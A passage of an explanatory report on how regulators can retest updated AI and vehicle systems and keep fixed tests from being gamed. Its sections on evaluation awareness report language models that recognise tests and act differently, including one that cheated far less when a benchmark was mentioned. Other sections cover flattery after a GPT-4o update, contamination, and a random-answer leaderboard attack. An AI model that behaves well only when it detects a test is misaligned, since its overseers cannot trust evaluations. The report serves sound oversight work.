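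The fourth update shows the danger of using one vehicle to represent others. Vehicles that had behaved alike before the update behaved differently afterwards, and the method saved three hours but missed two-thirds of the failing tests. An authority cannot tell in advance whether an update will change which vehicles behave alike, because the margins all come from the old version.

Missing individual failures matters less if the authority only has to decide whether to accept an update. At least one selected test failed for each of the five updates, so an authority that rejects an update after any failure would have rejected all five. The developer needs the full list of failures to repair the fault. Bombarda and colleagues also count a skipped test as found if its stand-in fails, so some of the failures they report are inferred and a developer would have to confirm them.

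Random order also did fairly well, because most of the updates broke roughly one test in four or five, or more. The last update broke only 7 tests and is probably the closest to a real mistake, and the margins helped a great deal there. A rival method, which starts with tests where signals such as acceleration jump suddenly, found its first failure after 1.6 tests on average, compared with 3.0 for CRISP, so an authority that stops at the first failure might prefer it. CRISP was better at placing all the failing tests early in the order.

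The results may not carry over to learned systems, because the simulated cars used a conventional controller and each update changed a setting that engineers could name. Retraining a pedestrian detector could affect its performance on images that it used to handle easily. If that happened, its old margins would be a poor guide to what to retest.

The margin by which a system passes a test is easy to record. Testers can measure how far from the dummy a parking car stops on every run, and a car that stops 60 centimetres away has more room for error than one that stops at 5 centimetres. For a chatbot, they can repeat each question and count the correct answers. After an update, they should retest a question it answered correctly in 17 of 20 runs before one it got right every time.

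### Updates that break what used to work

A higher average score after an update is no reason to skip a retest. Sheng and Lu compared language models and found that after every update, the models failed some problems they had previously solved. They found no universal signal for predicting which answers an update would break, so a regulator cannot count on being able to retest only the vulnerable items.

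A regulator can at least detect that something has gone wrong by rerunning a random sample of tests. Suppose the old version passed 125 tests and the update breaks 10 of them. Rerunning 20 of the 125 gives the regulator an 84% chance of including at least one broken test, and rerunning 40 gives a 98% chance. On average, though, a sample of 20 includes only 1.6 of the 10 broken tests, so the regulator should run the rest after one confirmed failure.

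Even running the whole suite may miss a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI said the update did well in its standard evaluations and in small trials with users, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Once released, the model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Regression tests can detect a decline only in what the suite measures, so a test body should also let a few experienced people use a new version without a script.

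Bombarda and colleagues cite a Jeep update that caused vehicles to lose drive power and a Tesla update that often disabled Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system. Regulators need to watch for failures like these in systems the update was not meant to change.

### Matching the retest to the change

How much to retest depends mainly on how well engineers can isolate the effect of a change. When they fix a bug in ordinary code, they can identify which part of the program the fix affects. After a model is retrained, nobody can tell which behaviour has stayed the same, so engineers have to rerun the whole active test suite.

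A new operating area can call for new tests even when the code stays the same. For example, a car approved for flat, indoor car parks might be allowed to use outdoor ones with steep ramps. The update may change only one setting, which Regulation 156 still counts as a software update. Testers who compared only the code would see little reason to retest, even though the car now faces rain, glare and slopes that its old tests never included.

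Replacing the base model creates the most uncertainty. If a company changes the language model behind its medicines chatbot, the old test results come from a different system, even if the chatbot keeps its name and appearance.

The table lists the recommended response to each type of change. Developers may use the term "bug fix" loosely, so the regulator should ask what changed. An update that combines several types needs all the tests in the relevant rows.

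| Type of change | What to ask the developer for | What to run | Likely legal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix in ordinary code | The changed parts, the systems that depend on them, and the case that exposed the bug | The test for the bug, tests of the affected requirements, the narrowest passes and a random sample of the rest; everything if one of these fails unexpectedly | Often no new approval, though the maker must record its reasons |
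| Retraining | The new training data, the reason for retraining, and results for both versions on the same tests | The whole active suite on the new version, compared with the approved one, plus some tests from the pool | Further tests before an extension, or release under an FDA plan that covers it |
| New operating area | A list of conditions that differ from the approved area | Existing tests under the new conditions, and new tests for anything they leave out; if the software is unchanged, only a sample under the old conditions | Further tests or a new approval; under the AI Act, a new assessment if the intended purpose changes |
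| Changed base model | The names and versions of both models, and any changes to instructions and filters | The active suite and the rest of the pool, as for a new product, plus unscripted use | A new approval or assessment, unless the developer planned the change and the regime allows it |

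## How fixed tests come to be gamed

Rerunning the same tests after every update gives developers more chances to learn them. The tests can then be gamed in four ways. The developer may design only for the tested condition, the system may behave differently during a test, the system may have been trained on the test's content, or the developer may make many attempts and report only the best.

### Designing only for the tested condition

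The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American research organisation that crash-tests cars and publishes safety ratings. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which a quarter of a car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, as might happen when a front corner strikes a tree. IIHS ran the test on the driver's side because cars often carry no passenger.

By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating, Good. To find out whether passengers had gained as much as drivers, IIHS repeated the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with Good driver-side ratings. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), only one performed at the level of a Good rating. Three were Acceptable, two were Marginal and one was Poor.

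The Toyota RAV4 was the car rated Poor. The crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. In the Nissan Rogue, one of the two cars rated Marginal, the difference was 10 inches. These were the only two cars whose sides looked different once engineers removed the bumper covers. The other Marginal car, a Subaru Forester, looked the same on both sides. IIHS thinks its maker probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side alone, which an inspector could not have seen.

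Some of the differences had other causes. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side, and in two of the cars the gap was small enough to be normal variation between tests. But IIHS also ran an older test, which covers 40% of the car's width, on the passenger side of the RAV4 and one other car, and both did well. Other organisations run that test on right-hand-drive cars, so manufacturers that sell worldwide have to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so the RAV4's passenger side was weak only in a kind of crash that nobody tested on that side.

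IIHS then began rating the passenger side too. *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018), from The Truth About Cars, reports that Ford had reinforced the driver's side of its Escape for the 2017 model year but not the passenger's. IIHS rated the Escape's passenger side Poor. But five of the seven small SUVs in a new group earned Good passenger-side ratings, according to the trade magazine FenderBender (2018). These were different cars from the 2016 group, so this is only rough evidence that the new rating changed designs.

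Manufacturers can also design for the severity of a test. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) reports that only one of 20 small SUVs earned a Good rating in a side-impact test that simulates faster crashes. A harder test would lower ratings even if nobody had designed for the old one, but the one Good rating shows that better protection was possible.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

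American authorities tested diesel emissions in a laboratory, where each car followed a fixed procedure. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected this procedure. The software used signs including the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had run, according to the official violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced their effect in normal driving.

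In the laboratory, the cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times that limit, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, gives a range of 10 to 40 times the limit. For the larger 3.0-litre engines, EPA put the figure at up to nine times the limit.

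In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the difference by measuring emissions from cars in use. They found raised emissions in both older Volkswagen diesels and newer ones with a different exhaust treatment. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, these results led EPA and its Californian counterpart to investigate. Volkswagen admitted using the software in September 2015. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

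The software had been in some cars since model year 2009, so the laboratory test had failed to reveal it for about six years. Repeating the test would have made the authorities more confident in a wrong result.

### Language models that recognise evaluations

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the emissions test, but a language model may learn during training to recognize a test without anyone intending it to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

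*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model answered several questions about the origin of each of 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google model families, the newest model tested scored highest, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

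These scores measure what models can do when someone asks them directly, not how often a model considers the question unprompted or whether it then acts differently. They are also accurate only if the models answer honestly.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six open models. A simple measurement of this activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones in each model, with a score above 0.7 at the best point in the network. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts contained no sign that it had noticed a test. Some of the internal difference may reflect the different subjects of the prompts. Even so, a regulator should not treat a model's failure to mention a test as evidence that it has not recognised the test.

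AI models seem to be recognising tests more often. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models went within a few months from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. Anthropic uses internal measurements to estimate how often a model treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a real choice. It found this in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives these figures and criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

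A model's understanding of a test can make its results better or worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real situations was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, so some of them may have failed because they misunderstood the test.

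A small experiment with a newer model points towards the more familiar worry. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Mentioning the benchmark also hinted at what the test measured, so the result may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's finding about stated purposes.

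A regulator therefore cannot correct for a model's recognition that it is being tested by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

### Training on the test's content

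Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions, a model may reproduce memorized answers instead of solving the problems. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen without the developer noticing.

An early measurement used GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to have larger drops, though the relationship was moderate.

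A lower score could also mean that the new problems were harder, so Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new ones were if anything slightly easier.
- Two models released before GSM8k, which could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

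Contamination has since affected harder tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects, and a model passes a task if its fix passes the project's own tests. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some tasks, or even the original programmer's fix.

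Many of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Those tasks make up at least 16% of the whole set. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. One task could be passed only by using a setting that its description did not mention. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning shows that it had learned about the setting from the software's release history. It also solved 30 other tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model that had not been trained on the project could write a good repair and still fail, so a pass on such a task mainly shows that the model was trained on the answer.

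### Submitting the best of many attempts

A developer can also raise a score by chance. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. In early 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10.

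Singh and colleagues tried this themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models in the ranking.

The difference between the identical copies' scores could be chance, as Arena replied, because their ranges of uncertainty overlap. But a company that keeps the best of several scores benefits from that chance variation. If identical copies each have a score with standard error σ, the highest score is too high by an average of about 0.56σ for two copies, 1.54σ for ten and 2σ for 27. The margins in the experiment were about 20 points either way, which implies a σ of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points on average.

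Arena estimates the gain from private testing at only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. This fits a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible because more votes make a score less noisy. Arena also argues that the advantage fades as new votes arrive after release, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows private tests of several versions, but marks the scores as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes.

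Small leads in a ranking may mean little even without private attempts. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models in another ranking and found that 391 were too small to rule out chance. They also calculated how many hidden attempts it would take to remove the statistical support for each of the other three leads. One lost its support if the developer had tried three or more versions. That number depends on how alike the versions are, because similar versions tend to get the same questions right and so give the developer fewer separate chances. By their calculation, 27 related versions can count for as few as 5 independent ones or as many as 19.

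The same thing can happen with a pass-or-fail test. In the parking test with 299 runs and no failures allowed, a car that fails 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing. If its maker could take the official test 27 times and discard the failed attempts, the chance of at least one pass would be 75%. Trying 27 versions on the maker's own track is much less harmful, because the best performer must still pass a fresh official test, and its chance of doing so is only 5% if its true failure rate is 1%. An authority should therefore worry most about repeated official attempts, including any at another technical service or in another country.

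Private attempts can also reveal the test. Developers who test a model on Arena can collect the questions people ask it. Singh and colleagues found that testing three versions instead of one raised the share of questions collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. When the researchers trained a model on Arena data, its win rate on a related fixed test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

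### When fixed tests hold up

Public tests do not always lose their value. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new pictures for ImageNet and another well-known image test, following the original methods. Models scored lower on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and hidden scores in many machine-learning competitions, where entrants could check their public score repeatedly, and found little sign that this had distorted the results. In the arithmetic study, the leading models of 2024 did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones.

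These results are more reassuring for someone choosing the best system, who needs only the ranking to be right, than for a regulator, who also needs the scores to be accurate. Suppose three systems score 96%, 93% and 91% on an old test and 91%, 88% and 86% on a fresh one. The ranking is the same, but if the pass mark is 90%, all three pass the old test and only the first passes the fresh one.

Another reply is that regulators want developers to design for the test. IIHS encouraged manufacturers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, and drivers of those cars were better protected. Training on test-like material can also teach a real skill. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6% lower on the new arithmetic problems but still solved more than half of them.

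This reply works when the tested condition matters in itself and the improvement carries over to normal use. It justifies strengthening the driver's side of a car, but not claiming that the whole car is safe. It does not excuse Volkswagen's software, which gave the public almost none of the benefit the test was supposed to measure.

### Signs a regulator can observe

A regulator can look for gaming by making comparisons, even without access to a system's internals. A large difference can have an innocent explanation, so the table lists what to check before accusing anyone.

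| What to compare | What suggests gaming | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The tested condition and a similar untested one | Much worse results in the untested condition | Normal variation, or a harder condition |
| The official test and ordinary use | Far more failures or emissions in use | Wear, weather, or use outside the approved conditions |
| Old questions and new ones of the same kind | Lower scores on the new questions | Harder new questions |
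| Passing results and expert opinion | Experts reject many of the passes | A pass criterion that leaves out something important |
| The first published score and later fresh runs | A clear fall | Chance, or an update to the system |
| The same task with and without signs of a test | Different behaviour | Wording that changed the task itself |

Expert review can reveal a problem even when scores are rising. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four software maintainers to review repairs that had passed the SWE-bench Verified benchmark (METR, 2026). The maintainers would not have accepted many of the repairs. However, they covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and a repair can fail review for reasons unrelated to gaming, such as untidy code.

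A regulator needs a fair number of questions to tell whether a chatbot does worse on new questions than on old ones. Suppose it answers 90% of the old questions correctly and 82% of the new ones. With 100 questions in each set, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. With 300 in each, that falls to about 0.5%. The regulator also has to show that the new questions are no harder. It can use the checks from the arithmetic study, including trying both sets on older systems that cannot have seen either.

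A more direct sign is that a system produces information it should not have. A model that can reproduce a test question from its reference number has almost certainly been exposed to that question. A pass on a task that nobody could solve from the instructions alone is just as suspicious, so it is worth keeping a record of faulty tests even after removing them from the active suite.

An authority's own files may show signs that a maker is selecting favorable test results. A maker that repeatedly withdraws an application after a poor test and then resubmits a nearly identical product may be waiting for a lucky result. It may also be fixing real faults, so the authority should ask what changed between attempts.

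None of these signs proves gaming by itself. The laboratory results could not explain the road measurements of Volkswagen's cars, and the company admitted the cause only after more than a year of further tests and enquiries.

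## Keeping tests reusable by hiding, varying and replacing them

A developer cannot train on a test it has never seen, but every result it receives reveals something about the hidden content. In most machine-learning competitions, entrants can see the questions and only the answers are secret. Suppose an authority runs a test this way, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions about medicines, and returns only a score. A developer scores 71.3%, changes its answer to question 1, and scores 71.4%. It now knows the right answer to that question, and it could learn the rest with 999 more submissions.

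### What each score gives away

Faster methods exist. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit many sheets of random answers.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

With 1,000 questions and 400 random sheets, the final sheet would score about 64%. On new questions it would score 50%, the same as guessing. Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden answers about 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Gaining 5 points takes about 50 submissions on a test with 1,000 questions, but only about 10 on a test with 200.

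If a test has n items and a developer makes k submissions, each chosen using earlier scores, the error in the final score can grow in proportion to √(k/n). If the developer fixed all k versions in advance, the error would grow only in proportion to √(log k / n). These formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how fast the error grows, not its exact size. In the example, √(k/n) is 63 points, while the attack gains 14 points.

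Adding random noise to each score slows the leak. Noise of typical size σ makes a score wrong by about σ, but it also makes the score less informative, and the developer's gain after k submissions falls to about √k/(nσ). The total error is smallest when these two amounts are equal, which gives

σ ≈ k^(1/4)/√n.

With noise, sixteen times as many submissions would double the error instead of quadrupling it. To allow 100 submissions with the same error as one, an authority would need 10 times as many test items with noise and 100 times as many without it.

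### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a method called Thresholdout, which answers in detail only when a developer has gone wrong. An authority could use it like this:

1. Draw two sets of items from the same source. Publish one for practice and hide the other.
2. Score each submitted version on both sets.
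3. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, reply only that the practice score holds.
4. If they differ by more, return the hidden score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget of such replies.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering until there is a new hidden set.

The threshold also varies slightly at random, so that a developer cannot find the hidden score by approaching it in small steps. With a threshold of about 4 points, a chatbot that scores 94% on the practice set and 93% on the hidden one gets only a confirmation. If its developer then trains it on the practice questions and the scores become 99% and 92%, the reply might be 91.4%.

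The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than n². This guarantee is of little use for a small suite. With 200 items in each set and scores near 90%, chance alone typically produces a gap of 3 points. The authority would need a threshold of about 6 points to avoid frequent false alarms, and it would then miss smaller amounts of overfitting.

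Under Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, the authority compares each new version's score with the best score it has announced so far. If the new score is higher by more than a set step, the authority announces it, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 2 points, three successive versions that score 81.3%, 82.9% and 84.6% would receive the replies 82%, 82% and 84%. The developer cannot tell whether its second version was better or worse than its first.

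Blum and Hardt attacked a simulated ranking based on 4,000 hidden answers. Ordinary scores quickly became misleading, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from chance. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions from a 200-team competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original scoring. Little overfitting had occurred under the original scoring, which suggests that ordinary competitors do much less damage than a deliberate attacker.

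The Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items, so extra submissions raise it very little while a small set of items raises it a lot. For 200 items and 20 submissions, the formula gives an error of 35 points, no better than the 32 for ordinary scoring. A developer with several accounts can also weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so an authority should count the submissions of related companies together.

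A more basic problem for regulators is that the Ladder repeats the best earlier score even when the latest version is worse, which would hide the declines that a regression test should find. The Ladder suits a practice service for developers better than an official test.

### Returning only a verdict

An authority with a small test suite can protect it better by revealing less about each result. Dwork and colleagues show that short replies limit how far a developer can adapt to hidden data. At the extreme, the authority replies only "fail" until the first "pass". A developer making a third attempt has then learned nothing about the hidden cases except that the first two attempts failed.

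If a bad car has at most a 5% chance of passing each attempt, it has at most a 25% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even if the authority reuses the same cases. To keep the total at 5%, the authority can lower the chance per attempt to 1%. In the parking test with a 1% failure limit, this requires 459 clean runs per attempt instead of 299.

A developer that hears only "fail" may struggle to find the fault, so the authority might also name the first clause the car failed. With six clauses, the second attempt could be any of six versions, depending on the reply, and the third any of 36. Together with the first attempt, that makes 43 possible versions. Keeping the total chance of a wrong pass at 5% over three attempts then takes 673 clean runs, compared with 408 for a bare verdict. For many authorities, the extra 265 runs would be reasonable if they let the developer know what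 to fix.

### Four schemes in use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs two of these schemes. One compares face recognition software, and the other checks software that encrypts or signs data. Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars for consumers. China's scheme is a national standard for generative AI services.

| Scheme | Public | Hidden | What varies | When content changes | Main cost |
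|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition | Software interface, test plans, results | The photographs | The software; the photographs stay the same | The entry rules set no date | Storing the photographs and running all the software |
| NIST cryptography | The standards and the program that generates tests | The inputs, until the session starts | Inputs, matched to the product's functions | Every session | Writing a program that knows every right answer |
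| Euro NCAP | Scenarios, ranges, variations, scoring | Which cases testers will drive | Speeds, points of impact and one extra variation | New draw for each car; next major revision planned for 2029 | Track time, and predictions for every case |
| China's AI standard | Risk types, minimum numbers, pass marks | The questions, if whoever builds the bank keeps them secret | The questions drawn | At least monthly | Writing and checking questions |

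**Face recognition.** Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs it keeps private. The main collection that NIST (2020) describes had 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), last updated in April 2025, a developer may normally make one submission every four months. At that rate, 50 submissions would take more than 16 years. The random-answer attack would also gain less than a tenth of a point against millions of photographs. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) bans anonymous entries, which makes it harder to use several accounts.

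The limit slows honest developers too. NIST ran a separate evaluation of face recognition in video in two phases. *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) records that developers received report cards on the first phase in July 2024 and then had about two months to submit to the second. This gave them only one official chance to use the feedback.

A regulator can copy this scheme only if it can run the product itself. When it sends a question to a chatbot on a provider's servers, the provider can record the question. The regulator should treat that question as known to the provider, unless it is testing a deposited copy or using secure hardware.

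In NIST's tests of cryptographic products, a company first declares what its product can do, such as the message lengths it accepts. NIST's server generates matching inputs, the product processes them, and the server checks the outputs. NIST points out that the test is entirely black-box, since the company never hands over the product. The program that generates the inputs is public (NIST, *Automated Cryptographic Validation Test System Generators and Validators*, 2022). Publishing it does little harm because there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to memorise the answers.

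NIST's *ACVP Protocol* (2024) lists speed as one aim, so that companies can release validated security fixes sooner. But fresh inputs do not prove which product produced the outputs, since a company could run the inputs through someone else's correct program. To get an official listing, a company has to test through a laboratory.

The scheme works because a cryptographic standard fixes the right output for every input. Part of a medicines test could work the same way, with a program combining drugs, ages and body weights from an official dose table into thousands of new questions with known answers. But no such table exists for judging whether a chatbot responded well to a frightened patient.

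Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) divides each scenario into a grid of cases, for example by the car's speed and where it would hit a pedestrian. Before testing, the manufacturer predicts the result of every case as a colour, from green for the best result to red for no points. Euro NCAP then draws three to five cases at random from the standard range and two from a harder one. It skips the cases the manufacturer marked red.

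Testers also add one randomly chosen variation to each scenario's standard cases. A pedestrian might walk 3 km/h faster or start closer to the car's path. If the car does worse than predicted, testers repeat the case without the variation. A manufacturer that disputes a failure in a case without a variation can pay for two more runs, and the car must pass both. The protocol allows a tolerance of 2 km/h in impact speed to account for differences between laboratories.

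The scoring discourages false predictions, at least when the manufacturer offers no simulations to support them. If a car would fail six of the 30 standard cases in a scenario, a manufacturer that admits this gets 80% of the points. If it instead marks all 30 green and Euro NCAP draws three, there is a 50% chance of drawing at least one of the six. One failure cuts the score to 67% and two or more cut it to zero, so the manufacturer would get about 77% on average. If the predictions come from approved simulations, the score falls in proportion to the failures. Marking every case green then earns the same 80% on average as admitting the failures, and only the separate checks on the simulations discourage it.

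Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* why Euro NCAP added this variety. In early trials, some cars that did well in the basic scenario did much worse when testers put traffic cones beside the road or partly hid the pedestrian. The scenario in which a car ahead brakes used to have four test cases. It now covers eleven combinations of speed and seven points of impact, although testers normally drive only five cases. Sampling keeps the track work manageable, but the manufacturer has to make many more predictions.

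About 80% of the points still come from the standard range, and roughly 10% each come from the harder range and the added variations. For rain and sun glare, Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's own road data, because testers cannot easily repeat these conditions on a track.

**China's standard.** An appendix to the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 2025, recommends a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the AI service's answers must be free of these risks. Assessors also use two smaller banks to check whether the service refuses dangerous questions and answers harmless ones.

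The clause requires an update to the main bank at least once a month but sets no minimum number of new questions, so replacing one question would satisfy its wording. Replacing a tenth of the bank each month would mean writing and checking 2,400 questions a year.

Drawing test questions at random hides little from a provider that built the question bank. Two draws of 1,000 from the same 2,000 questions share 500 on average. The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve their models and then retest the models. This makes sense during development, but if assessors draw from the same bank, a 90% score may show only that the model has learned those questions. An authority could avoid this by writing a separate bank for official tests.

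### Does a developer have a right to see the test?

A developer can object that hidden tests are unfair because nobody should lose an approval for breaking a rule they could not know. The US rule that vehicle safety standards must be objective supports this argument. The usual reply is that an authority can publish the requirement, the pass criterion and the full range of conditions, and hide only which cases it will test, just as learner drivers know the traffic rules but not the route of their driving test.

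US vehicle law already allows this approach. Under section 571.4 of the federal vehicle safety regulations, when a standard uses the word "any" with a range of values, NHTSA may generally choose any value in that range for its test. A manufacturer has to comply with the whole range, and can check this itself before selling the car.

An authority can publish a great deal about how it varies its tests. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives exact layouts for the variations, down to the thickness of a traffic light pole. A manufacturer could prepare for all of them, and a car that handled them all would be safer than one prepared for a single layout. But Euro NCAP issues ratings and cannot ban a product, so its example does not settle what a court would accept from an authority that can.

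The reply fails when the hidden cases depend on rules that have not been published. If a parking regulation forbids "undue delay" and the authority defines this as 30 seconds only in a secret scoring sheet, the manufacturer does not know what the law requires. The same is true of a chatbot test in which the assessors have privately decided what counts as a harmful answer. The authority has to publish such interpretations, with examples, before it can fairly hide the cases. It should also leave out questions on which its experts disagree.

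Random draws can also lead to unequal treatment. A car that fails one in ten of the permitted cases has a 27% chance of failing at least one of three drawn cases. Two identical cars of this kind would get different verdicts 40% of the time. An authority can reduce the role of luck by drawing more cases and taking a fixed number from each level of difficulty.

A developer also can't challenge a failure without learning what happened. The authority can disclose the failed cases after the verdict and replace them in the hidden set. Before the test, it can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of cases drawn for it, so that the developer can later check that the list wasn't changed. These safeguards answer most of the objection, but the authority has to budget for replacing every case it discloses.

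### Anchor items

Anchor items are items that stay the same from one version of a test to the next, so that results remain comparable when the authority replaces the others.

For example, the authority can divide a hidden set of 400 questions into four blocks of 100 and replace the oldest block each year, so that any two consecutive years share 300 questions. If chatbots averaged 88% on the shared questions in 2027 and 90% in 2028, they improved by 2 points on the same material, however hard the new block is.

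If the 2028 chatbots score only 84% on the new block, the authority can test a few stored models that predate both sets of questions, as in the study of arithmetic problems. If those models also score about 6 points lower on the new block, the authority can allow for the harder questions when it compares years. If they score the same on both sets, the old questions have probably leaked.

One stored model is not enough, because a score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. The anchor questions should also resemble the rest of the set. If they are all about painkillers, they cannot show whether answers about antibiotics have improved.

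On a test track, the authority could keep one dummy position the same every year and choose the others at random. Manufacturers will soon know the fixed position, so the authority should use it to compare results across years and rely on the random positions for evidence about the rest of the range.

### When to retire a test

Anchors need particular care, because they stay in use longest and have the most time to leak. An authority can decide in advance to take a hidden test out of the active suite as soon as one of these things happens:

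1. Its content becomes public, or a system reproduces details that nobody gave it.
2. A developer has used all the attempts that the authority allowed for that set of cases. The set is then finished for that developer, and for everyone if developers share results.
3. Current systems do better on it than on new tests, by clearly more than the stored reference systems do.
4. Reviewers find that its pass criterion is wrong, or that nobody could pass it from the instructions alone.

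The second condition works only if the authority sets the number of attempts before testing starts. In the parking example, 459 hidden cases allow five attempts if each returns only a verdict. A sixth attempt would need new cases or a stricter test from the beginning.

A perfect pass rate is not a reason to retire a conformance test, because the test may be why every product complies. Cars, for example, may all have good brakes because they have to pass a brake test. This differs from a benchmark meant to help people choose between systems, which stops being useful for that once every system passes. If money is short, the authority can run the conformance test on a random sample of products, as long as manufacturers cannot predict which ones.

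Once a replacement for the same clause is in the active suite, the authority can publish the old test as practice material. It should also keep a copy in the pool, marked with the publication date, because a pass before that date is stronger evidence than a pass after it.

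## Fixed tests beside safety cases and in-service monitoring

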